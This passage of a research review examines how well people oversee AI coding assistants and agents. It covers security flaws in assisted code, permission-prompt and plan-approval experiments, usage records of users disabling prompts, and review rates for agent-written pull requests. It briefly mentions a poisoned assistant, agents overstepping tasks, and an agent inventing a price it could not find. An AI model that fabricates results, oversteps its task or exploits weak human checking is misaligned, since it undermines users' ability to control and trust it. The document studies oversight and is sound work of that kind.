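An all-or-nothing measure can't show a difference when everyone fails. The counts of individual flaws are more useful. They very slightly favour Copilot, but the difference could be due to chance. Each developer worked both with and without Copilot, but on different tasks, so every comparison within a task is between two groups of 22 people.

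The experiment makes it harder to blame the assistant for these flaws. Even if Copilot suggested code without the certificate check, all the developers who had no AI left it out too (*h* was 100%), so Copilot couldn't have made this flaw more common.

Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 24 studies and likewise found reports of both improvements and risks. Results vary partly because *p*, the rate at which the assistant writes flawed code, depends heavily on the request. Sandoval and colleagues cite one test in which about 40% of Copilot's suggestions had security flaws, in situations chosen because such flaws were likely. In another test they cite, certain flaws appeared in only about 2% of Copilot's answers to general programming exercises. Mousavi and colleagues cite a rate of 70% for ChatGPT on Java security functions,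 and about 30% for AI-written snippets that developers had put into projects on GitHub.

These rates come from older models, so they are a poor guide to current models. They also depend on how researchers look for flaws. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), a newer comparison of several models, identified flaws by reading the code and didn't test whether an attacker could exploit them.

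### Confidence in assisted code

Perry and colleagues also asked participants how secure they thought their answers were. On all five tasks, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did, but on four of the tasks their answers were less often secure. If this finding holds, it matters for reviewing code as well as writing it, because an overconfident developer is less likely to ask a colleague for a second look.

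The newer evidence doesn't clearly show that using an assistant makes developers more confident that their code is secure. Mousavi and colleagues asked developers after each task whether they agreed that they had solved it securely. On the connection task, 14 of the 22 developers using Copilot agreed, compared with 17 of the 22 working without it. On the Gmail task, 17 agreed with Copilot and 14 without. The total across both tasks was therefore 31 of 44 whether or not they used Copilot, and everyone who agreed was wrong. More people using Copilot had working Gmail code, which might explain their greater confidence on that task.

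Three of 44 people disagreed outright when they had used Copilot, compared with 8 of 44 when they hadn't, which fits Perry and colleagues' result. But Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of Copilot on these answers. Developers clearly overestimated the security of their code, but it isn't clear that the assistant was the reason.

In Perry and colleagues' assisted group, participants who wrote secure code trusted the assistant less. On the folder task, those with a secure answer rated their trust at 1.5 on average, and those with an insecure answer at 4.0. On the signing task, the averages were 1.0 and 3.5. Only four assisted participants solved the folder task securely and only one signed the message securely, so the averages for secure answers are based on very few people. Participants also gave their ratings after finishing the tasks, so some may have distrusted the assistant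 because they had spotted its mistakes. In that case, their knowledge would explain both the distrust and the better code.

How people used the suggestions is consistent with that. Participants with security experience copied 9% of the assistant's outputs on the encryption task, compared with 22% for those without it. The figures were 7% and 25% on the database task, but the two groups hardly differed on the signing and folder tasks. Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced.

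Distrusting an assistant's suggestion only helps if the developer can improve on it. In Jost and colleagues' experiment, developers without security experience who used the paid version of Gemini avoided 2.7 of the five flaws on average, while those with security experience avoided 2.0. These groups had only 19 and 31 people, and security experience had no significant effect overall. But Jost and colleagues suggest that the less experienced developers may have relied more on Gemini, which could have been the better choice for something like password storage. One participant admitted not knowing enough about security to tell whether Gemini's code was insecure.

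### Whether people notice

In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh and colleagues ran an experiment with a poisoned assistant, one tampered with so that it suggests insecure code. According to Jost and colleagues' summary, the experiment involved 30 professional developers, and those with the poisoned tool were more likely to write insecure code. They evidently accepted some of the bad suggestions. But a sabotaged assistant is worse than an ordinary one, so the result doesn't show how much harm inattention does in normal use.

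Mousavi and colleagues looked at what developers asked Copilot to do. Only seven of the 44 developers mentioned security in their prompts, and five of those had copied the words from the task description. The other two asked Copilot to review its code. For one, Copilot removed a dangerous setting that accepted any certificate. For the other, it recommended several improvements, but the developer stopped work without making them.

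The researchers then reopened the 38 chat sessions that were still available and asked Copilot to improve the code "based on security best practices". It corrected the outdated encryption standard in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing certificate check in 42%. In the Gmail programs it neither added PKCE nor mentioned that it was missing. A general request to improve security would therefore have fixed some of the flaws, but for others the developer would have had to know about the safeguard already.

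For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers about security, then observed 14 of them working with Gemini CLI, a coding agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers chose between adding a feature, starting a project and fixing a bug. The instructions didn't mention security, but each task had a security problem to consider. For example, in the bug-fixing task, the file-upload code could mix up different users' files when several people uploaded at once.

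None of the 14 participants mentioned security in their first prompt, even though they had just discussed it in the interview and some had named the relevant kinds of flaw. However, one passage in the paper implies that two of them did mention it. Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI tools lead engineers to put off thinking about security until they review the code. Engineers first describe what the program should do and let the AI write it.

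Only two of the 14 engineers found a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out. One saw at once that Gemini's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained and learned of a way to overload the service. The remaining 12 either didn't check the code's security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. Neither seniority nor years of working with AI predicted who would find a problem.

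The volunteers might have checked the code more carefully at work. One engineer was satisfied with the result for the study but added that "in actual job life, I wouldn't be." Another thought the problem was real, and described becoming lazy with AI tools and no longer reading code line by line. With 14 volunteers and three different tasks, the study can't show how common either attitude is.

Bappy and colleagues didn't observe anyone working without AI, so they can't show that engineers now think about security at a different stage of their work. Their account of how engineers used to work comes from interviews and earlier research, and it assumes that people who write code themselves think about security as they go. The experiment by Mousavi and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. The 22 developers who wrote the encrypted connection without AI all left out the certificate check,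 even though they knew that the researchers would judge the connection's security.

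## Experiments on approving an agent's commands and plans

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers measured how often people stop a dangerous command at a permission prompt. Smaller experiments have tested whether people notice flaws in an agent's plan, its individual steps or its finished work.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no harm. Anthropic tested the automated check in auto mode on the same commands.

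The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the check stopped 937, or 89.0%. Anthropic reports that the check stopped 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped six that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows from these numbers:

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
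| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Chance can't explain a gap this large. The margin of error on the testers' 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way.

Together, the testers and the check stopped 943 commands, so adding a person to the check raises the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. This is partly because people and the check tended to miss the same commands. Testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the check also stopped, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands the check allowed, instead of six.

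The overlap is probably real, but the announcement doesn't say how many different commands the researchers used. If they repeated a small set, one or two commands that were hard to recognise could account for much of the overlap. The 89.6% also holds only if people would behave the same way knowing that a check was running. They might read more carefully if the check left them with fewer prompts, or less carefully if they relied on it.

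### Tired testers or different testers

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The check did equally well early and late, which suggests the later commands weren't harder to recognise.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment didn't measure whether any individual became less careful. It compared people who saw the command early with other people who saw it late. The obvious explanation for the difference is fatigue, or habituation, in which people respond less and less to a request they have seen many times, but the two groups may also have differed from the start. For example, someone who approves everything without reading it gets through more prompts in an hour, so they are more likely to reach 50.

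This difference alone could produce the whole drop. Suppose a third of testers are careful and stop 41% of dangerous commands, the rest stop 5%, and nobody gets tired. Early on, when everyone is still taking part, testers stop 17% of dangerous commands on average. If only the careless testers reach 50 prompts, the rate at that point is 5%.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving everyone the same number of prompts and choosing at random when the dangerous one appears. The announcement doesn't make clear whether Anthropic did this.

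Other evidence, including the flight simulations by Parasuraman and colleagues, makes some fatigue plausible. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. These accounts are self-reported, but they describe a change within the same person.

Even if fatigue explains the entire drop, it accounts for few of the misses. Testers who saw the dangerous command early still approved it about 83% of the time. If everyone had done as well, testers would have stopped about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and 874 would still have got through. The testers who saw it early may already have answered several prompts, though, and some may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from their own work.

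Rarity doesn't seem to fully explain the misses either. The volunteers in Wolfe and colleagues' visual search experiment missed 30% of rare tools, while Anthropic's testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands. Wolfe's volunteers knew what they were looking for, whereas Anthropic's testers had a coding task to finish and nobody had told them to expect a dangerous command.

### What the 13.6% leaves out

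Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Without that false-alarm rate, readers can't tell how many of the 143 refusals came from people who recognised the danger. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of prompts. If the testers refused the same share of all prompts for unrelated reasons, they would have stopped about 32 of the dangerous commands without noticing anything wrong. If they refused harmless prompts as often as dangerous ones, 13.6% of the time, they weren't telling the two kinds apart. The comparison doesn't give the check's false-alarm rate either.

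However, some testers counted as missing the danger may have recognised it and approved the command anyway, because they had nothing to lose.

It is also unclear how well the testers could judge commands. The announcement calls them "professional testers" in its text but developers in its chart caption. A professional app tester may not know what a particular shell command does.

Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had a commercial interest in a large gap. The announcement doesn't state who chose the dangerous commands. Anthropic built the check to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the researchers picked commands from these categories, the check would do better in the experiment than against other kinds of danger.

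The day after the announcement appeared, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed that asking people to approve every few steps won't keep them safe, and that auto mode is better. He pointed out that the check would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do harm.

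The experiment is good evidence that most people will approve a clearly dangerous command when they are busy with another task and have nothing to lose, but weaker evidence that developers at work stop only about one in seven such commands.

### Prompts in plain language

Another experiment did measure false alarms, and its participants performed far better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's request and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

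Of these participants, 34 had to approve or refuse every action. They stopped 142 of 238 unrequested actions (60%) and refused about 6% of the requested ones. Overall, they approved 73% of the actions and took about eight seconds per decision.

The prompts described each action in ordinary words, including the recipient or the amount of money. A coding agent's permission prompt usually shows the command itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about agents' handling of files, and lists approval prompts that didn't show the effect on files as a contributing factor in 31 of them.

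Other differences may matter just as much. More than a third of the assistant's actions were unrequested, and the session ended after 18 prompts. Before the session, participants answered eight questions about what they would let an assistant do, which may have made them more cautious.

An unrequested action can be harmless. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Participants stopped 68% of the unrequested actions other than the airport call.

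Yan also tried two ways of reducing the number of prompts. In one group of 44 people, an AI model allowed eight of the actions and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. These participants should have refused most of the prompts they saw, but they stopped only 54% of the unrequested actions, slightly fewer than the people who reviewed every action themselves. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful. This may be because the sessions were too short for anyone to get tired.

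The remaining 35 people set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they were still prompted for most decisions. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The group stopped only 40% of unrequested actions, including those their rules blocked automatically.

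Yan added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them. It isn't clear why this group approved more, but people may have felt that setting the rules had already protected them.

Participants in the rules group were asked 56 times to approve an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved it 24 times. These approvals are harder to explain as a disagreement with Yan about what the assistant should do, though participants might still have changed their minds once they saw the action in context.

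### Approving a plan

People have more time to think about a plan than about a prompt to approve a single command, and Claude Code users reject plans much more often than single commands. But the higher rejection rate doesn't show whether they notice mistakes.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people did six everyday tasks with an AI agent in a simulation. For each task, the agent wrote a plan and then carried it out one step at a time. Three of the six initial plans contained mistakes. Some participants could edit the plans, some could supervise each step, some could do both and some could do neither.

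He and colleagues asked all participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. The table covers the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans. The distrust column combines those who supervised the steps with those who didn't.

| Task | Plan | People who distrusted it | Correct results, unsupervised | Correct results, steps supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 16% | 0% | 0% |
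| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 16% | 78% | 72% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 6% | 44% | 42% |
| Set and change an alarm | Sound | 4% | 95% | 89% |
| Book a return flight | Sound | 15% | 98% | 91% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 19% | 6% | 23% |

On average, these people distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans, which is close to the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. But they also distrusted about 13% of the sound plans, so overall they showed no ability to tell the two apart. Because Anthropic's experiment lacks a false-alarm rate, its catch rate doesn't show whether its testers did any better.

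The figures may understate how well people judged the plans. The flawed plan for paying the credit card debt usually worked, so it was reasonable to trust it. The plan for the currency exchanges never worked, because it put both exchanges into one step and the agent, which could take only one action per step, skipped one of them. But people could see this problem only if they knew how the agent would turn the plan into actions. They also had little reason to study a plan that they couldn't change.

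Letting people edit the plans helped only a little with that task, raising the share of correct results from zero to between 10% and 13%. On the alarm task, where the plan was already sound, editing lowered the share from 95% to 75% among people who didn't supervise the steps, and from 89% to 82% among those who did. Across all six tasks, editing produced no reliable improvement, although 104 of the 121 people who could edit changed at least one plan.

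Supervising the steps clearly helped only with the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People could reject that choice and tell the agent to try again, or specify the right action themselves. Supervision raised the share of correct results from 6% to only 23%. Seeing every step did not make people better at judging whether the result was correct.

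The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which newer models have replaced, so its error rate can't be used to judge current agents. The participants were crowd workers, who earned an extra £0.05 for each good plan and each correct result. A developer would usually know more about the project and care more about the outcome.

### Supervising an agent that operates a computer

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of dividing the work between person and agent, with 48 people supervising agents that operated live websites. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people's ability to intervene once such an action was visible didn't improve to the same extent. To intervene, participants had to realise in time that something on the screen needed their judgement.

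*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people supervising an agent on websites with manipulative designs couldn't tell whether it had taken the manipulation into account, because it didn't show them enough of what it had considered.

Showing people more information about an agent's work doesn't necessarily help them catch its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that displays its plan, a description of each action and screenshots. In the first experiment, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent three tasks at once, including a comparison of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made one up. Three people noticed, but none worked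 out the correct answer.

In the second experiment, participants only had to decide whether a finished answer was correct. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, checked answers using three kinds of summary. They took about six to nine minutes per answer on average, including the time spent explaining their thinking aloud.

Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues correctly judged 52% of the wrong answers and accepted 92% of the right ones. They correctly judged 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. These differences are uncertain because each format was used with different tasks. For some tasks, "insufficient information" also counted as a correct judgement.

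People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Sensible steps can still include one wrong price, and a summary of the steps may not show it.

In the last experiment, 12 people used a new display based on the checklist. They found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. With so few people, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate gain. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people who missed one with the old display.

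The catch rates in these experiments vary widely:

| Experiment | What people judged | Share that was bad | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, approving every action | Actions described in plain language | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| He and colleagues, plans not editable | Plans | 50% | About 13% | About 13% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second experiment | Finished answers | About 66% | 52% | 8% |

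Rarity can't explain all of this variation, since half the plans in He and colleagues' experiment were flawed and people distrusted few of them. A more likely factor is how easily people could see that something was wrong. Yan's participants could compare a plain description with what the user had asked for, while He and colleagues' participants had to predict how the agent would carry out a step. But the experiments differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't show whether this explanation is right.

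In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this factor more directly by varying how visible the errors were. Thirty-six people each completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent under three conditions: the agent's code was correct, contained a defect that made the automated checks fail, or contained a silent defect, which the checks missed. The researchers recorded participants' eye movements, heart activity and clicks.

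Participants readily identified faulty code when the checks failed, but often missed defects that the checks didn't catch, while feeling highly confident. Many did check the code, but some ran general tests that couldn't reveal the defect, and others saw evidence of it and misinterpreted it. On-screen activity is therefore a poor measure of how well someone is reviewing. A reviewer who looks closely only after a test fails also adds little protection against defects that the tests miss.

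## Usage records: what people do with permission prompts and plans

Unlike Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, usage records cover developers working on their own projects, where a bad command can do real damage.

### From 93% to 97%

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August, it reported 97%. If both figures measure the same thing, the refusal rate fell from 7% to 3%.

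The two figures may not measure the same thing. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* attributes the 93% to telemetry, the usage data that the program sends back to the company, but Anthropic didn't give the period, the number of users or the kinds of prompt behind either figure.

The mix of prompts may also have changed. Suppose users refuse 70 of 1,000 prompts, or 7%, then start giving the agent longer tasks that add 1,300 harmless prompts, which they rightly approve. They now refuse 70 of 2,300, or 3%, but are no less careful than before. Other changes raise the refusal rate. When users let routine commands run without a prompt, for example, the commands they object to make up a larger share of the remaining prompts.

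The people answering the prompts may also be different, because auto mode was new in March and let anyone tired of approving commands avoid doing so. So the two figures don't show that approvals rose, let alone that users became less careful.

### Careful reviewers also approve nearly everything

A reviewer that isn't clicking by reflex can still approve almost every request, as OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, shows. Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach, and needs approval only to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a second AI agent reviews these requests instead of the user. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed approval and the reviewer allowed 713, or 99%. The same reviewer refused 90% of synthetic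 examples in which an agent overstepped its task, such as by weakening security settings.

Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on requests that OpenAI's own users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. If it also catches about 90% of dangerous requests in real work, at most about 1% of the requests those users approved were dangerous by its standards. Real dangerous requests may be harder to recognise than synthetic ones, though.

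Anthropic found something similar with an earlier version of the check in auto mode. The check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, and Anthropic treats those blocks as false alarms. It blocked 83% of 52 actions in which Claude had really overstepped.

A developer who read every command and refused only the dangerous ones might therefore approve 99% of them. Claude Code's users refuse more than 1%, perhaps because they also turn down harmless commands they don't want. The comparison is rough, because the tools ask about different actions and staff at AI companies aren't typical users.

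Other records could show more about whether people read the prompts. A company could measure how quickly users answer, since somebody who approves a long command within half a second hasn't studied it. It could also measure whether users refuse risky commands more often than routine ones. Anthropic's posts report neither measure.

Anthropic says that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch and that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026), from Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, makes the same claim. In a support thread, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a reply on the company's behalf says that most people who approve commands by hand click "Run" without thinking. None of the three sources gives figures on attention. Anthropic's experiment, in which testers stopped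 13.6% of dangerous commands, is much better evidence of careless approval than the 97% figure.

### Turning the prompts off

Many developers also arrange not to see prompts at all. In August, Anthropic published these figures, giving June 2026 as the date for the rules:

| What Anthropic counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing shell commands | 49.5% |
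| Those allowing any shell command | 5% |
| Those allowing any program in a language such as Python | 43% |
| Users who had ever bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that began with prompts off | 25% |

Because a Python program can delete files or send data to a stranger, Anthropic considers a rule that allows Python practically the same as allowing everything. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active command-line users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

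Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command starting with "python". One person had set Codex to always allow a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections switched off. People at an AI company presumably know the risks better than most, so ignorance probably doesn't fully explain these choices.

Settings that let commands run without a prompt are stronger evidence of reduced checking than the 97% approval rate. A developer who allows all Python commands approves future ones before anyone can read them, while someone who approves a single command may have read it first. The approval rate also excludes commands that ran without a prompt. If half of an agent's commands run this way and users refuse 3% of the rest, they refuse only 1.5% of all commands.

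Whether the reduced checking is complacent depends on what the agent can reach. Anthropic supplies a ready-made container, a closed-off environment on the developer's machine, so that Claude Code can run unattended. A developer at the online shop could put a copy of the code in one, without passwords or customer data, and sensibly turn the prompts off. Turning them off would be reckless on a laptop connected to the live customer database. Anthropic's figures don't separate the two situations. The 62% also includes anyone who once clicked "don't ask again", even for something as harmless as listing files.

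Cursor has also reduced prompts, but its published figures measure how often agents are interrupted, not how users respond when an agent asks for approval. Haugland reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. According to Cursor, about 7% of chats in its automatic review mode are interrupted at least once.

Some developers turn prompts off for most work and turn them back on for higher-stakes work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode and verifies each action himself when Claude works on production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all his own coding, but when Claude reviews colleagues' pull requests on his behalf, he checks each review before it goes out.

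This looks like calibrated trust. But Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode, so their stories can't show how common such habits are.

### Why people reject more plans than commands

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. It infers that users scrutinise plans more. They may well, because plans are rarer than commands and use ordinary language. Anthropic introduced plan mode partly because users sometimes stopped paying attention to repeated prompts, and a plan lets them review all the intended work at once. The 39% rejection rate also suggests that people do not approve plans automatically.

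But a plan covers many actions, while a permission prompt covers only one, so the percentages exaggerate the difference. If a user has a 3% chance of refusing each prompt and each decision is independent, the chance of at least one refusal in *n* prompts is

1 − 0.97*ⁿ*.

Over 16 prompts, the chance of at least one refusal would reach 39%, the same as the chance of an objection to a single plan. Refusals probably cluster in sessions that go badly, with none in many others, so it might take more than 16 prompts to reach that figure. Even so, people object to a smaller share of prompts than plans partly because prompts divide the same work into smaller pieces.

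People also make different decisions at the two points. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model read the transcripts and listed the meaningful decisions in each. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

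Users therefore see a plan while they still have preferences to express. The shop's developer might reject the plan for the password reset because it adds a new mail library and the shop already pays for a mail service. The plan may contain no mistake, and the developer may only remember the mail service on seeing the library listed. By the time the agent asks to install a package or run the tests, the developer has usually settled such questions.

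Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, since the agent hasn't built anything yet and can revise the plan. A user may reject several plans for one task before being satisfied. At a 39% rejection rate, users turn down about 64 plans for every 100 they approve, and those rejections could be ordinary back-and-forth about what they want.

The records don't show how many of the rejected plans were flawed. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people distrusted sound plans about as often as flawed ones, so frequent objections don't necessarily mean that people are good at spotting flaws. Paying more attention to plans and less to commands helps with misunderstandings about the task, but helps much less with errors that appear only when the agent starts work.

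### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share exceeded 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

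Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It takes their higher interruption rate as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". If they had stopped paying attention, they should interrupt less.

That may be true of many users, but the same figures could have other explanations. Someone who approves each step can object by refusing a prompt, so turning prompts off shifts some objections from refusals to interruptions. For example, a new user who sees three prompts per turn and refuses 3% of them would refuse nine commands in 100 turns. If this user also interrupted five times, that would make 14 objections. An experienced user who had turned prompts off and interrupted nine times in 100 turns would have objected only nine times. If the logs count refusals and interruptions separately, interruptions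 can rise while people object less overall.

Turns may also become longer with experience. In its study of expertise, Anthropic found that Claude took about five actions per instruction from a novice and 12 per instruction from an expert. However, the study measured how well people knew the task, not how long they had used the tool. If new users' turns are as long as novices' and the longest-standing users' turns are as long as experts', an increase from 5 to 9 interruptions per 100 turns would be a decrease from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions.

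The averages may also compare different kinds of users. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, so these were very heavy users. Some of them may have worked this way from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also assign harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time encouraged newcomers to approve each action.

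The 9% is an average over all interactive use, so it doesn't show that the people who turned prompts off are the ones who interrupt. Half of them could be watching closely while the other half never look. The Decoder, a news site about AI, drew a less favourable conclusion from the study, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often" although they grant the agent more freedom.

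Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons people interrupted the agent. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In another 7% of interruptions, people had received enough help to continue alone. Some corrections may have prevented damage, but the categories don't show how many.

Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with people stepping in less because there was less need. However, Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and it might have missed the same errors that users did.

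Anthropic also looked at customers who build their own agents on its models. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Complex work isn't always dangerous, but if it tends to carry more risk, people are less involved where oversight matters more. However, approving every step of a long task is impractical, and someone may review the finished work later, which wouldn't appear in these records.

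Developers can step in when needed only if they are watching. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, which a developer can easily follow. But in Anthropic's data, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The engineer at Nuro described by Vorwerck often has three or four sessions running at once. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. He could still review the code in the morning, but it would have been too late to stop a harmful command.

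Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study from outside Anthropic, uses Claude Code records from companies that use Jellyfish's software. It classes supervision as low when a person is active for no more than 30% of a turn, which was the case in 9% of the shorter turns and 83% of the longest. Much of that increase follows from the definition, because a turn can only become long if nobody enters anything for a while. Jellyfish Research also can't tell whether a person stepped in to stop the agent or to give it more information.

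In its later post on containing Claude, Anthropic is more doubtful about this kind of supervision. It warns that users must be technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off track, and that this gets harder as agents write more complicated commands. It expects the approach to work much less well when one person supervises several agents.

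## Repository records: how much agent-written code is reviewed before it is merged

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, where anyone can read the history of a pull request. It lists comments by people and bots, formal verdicts such as an approval or a request for changes, later edits, and who merged the change and when. Researchers can collect these histories from thousands of projects and count how often somebody visibly checked an agent's code before it was merged.

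The history doesn't show whether someone read the code without commenting, such as a maintainer (one of the people who run a project) who checks every line and then merges the change. It also leaves out private chats between colleagues and any corrections the developer asked the agent to make before opening the pull request.

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the dataset behind much of this research. The dataset contains 932,791 pull requests that five agents wrote across 116,211 repositories: OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot's coding agent, Cursor and Claude Code. It ends on 1 August 2025, so it doesn't cover the agents developers use now.

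Most studies use a subset of AIDev containing 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), Codex wrote 21,799 of these pull requests, or 65%, and Claude Code only 459, so averages over the subset mostly reflect Codex. In the first version of the dataset, described in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), popular repositories were those with at least 500 stars. Some later studies still use that threshold, so two papers on "popular" AIDev repositories may cover different projects.

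### How often a person takes part

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that neither a person nor an AI reviewer had commented on 61.4% of the 33,596 pull requests. Only AI reviewers had commented on another 23%, so 84% had no recorded human review. Other researchers sometimes misquote the 61.4% as the share without human review.

The 84% may include changes that someone read. Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, and they acknowledge that some may have received a silent approval. They may also have missed some recorded reviews. Their total of 39,122 comments matches AIDev's table of general discussion comments, but AIDev stores formal verdicts and comments on particular lines of code in separate tables, with 28,875 and 19,450 entries. If Duma and colleagues left those tables out, they wouldn't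 have counted someone who commented only on particular lines as a reviewer.

People don't visibly review most human-written pull requests either. AIDev includes a sample of these from repositories with at least 500 stars. In the repositories that had both kinds, a person took part in 30.1% of agent-authored pull requests and 30.8% of human-written ones. In the remaining repositories, a person took part in 10% of agent-authored pull requests. The low overall figure may therefore depend more on which projects use agents than on how reviewers treat agent code.

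In the shared repositories, 25% of the human-written pull requests that received any review had only human reviewers, compared with 8% of the agent-authored ones. About a quarter of people's comments on agent-authored pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Someone who gives such an instruction may have read the code carefully or may only have seen that a test failed.

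### When the only reviewer is the agent's user

Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used a later and broader sample. They collected the full histories, up to February 2026, of 2,860 repositories that had at least ten stars and pull requests from both agents and people. They analyzed merged pull requests and averaged the results over projects, giving each project equal weight.

| People visibly involved | Agent-authored | Human-written |
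|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
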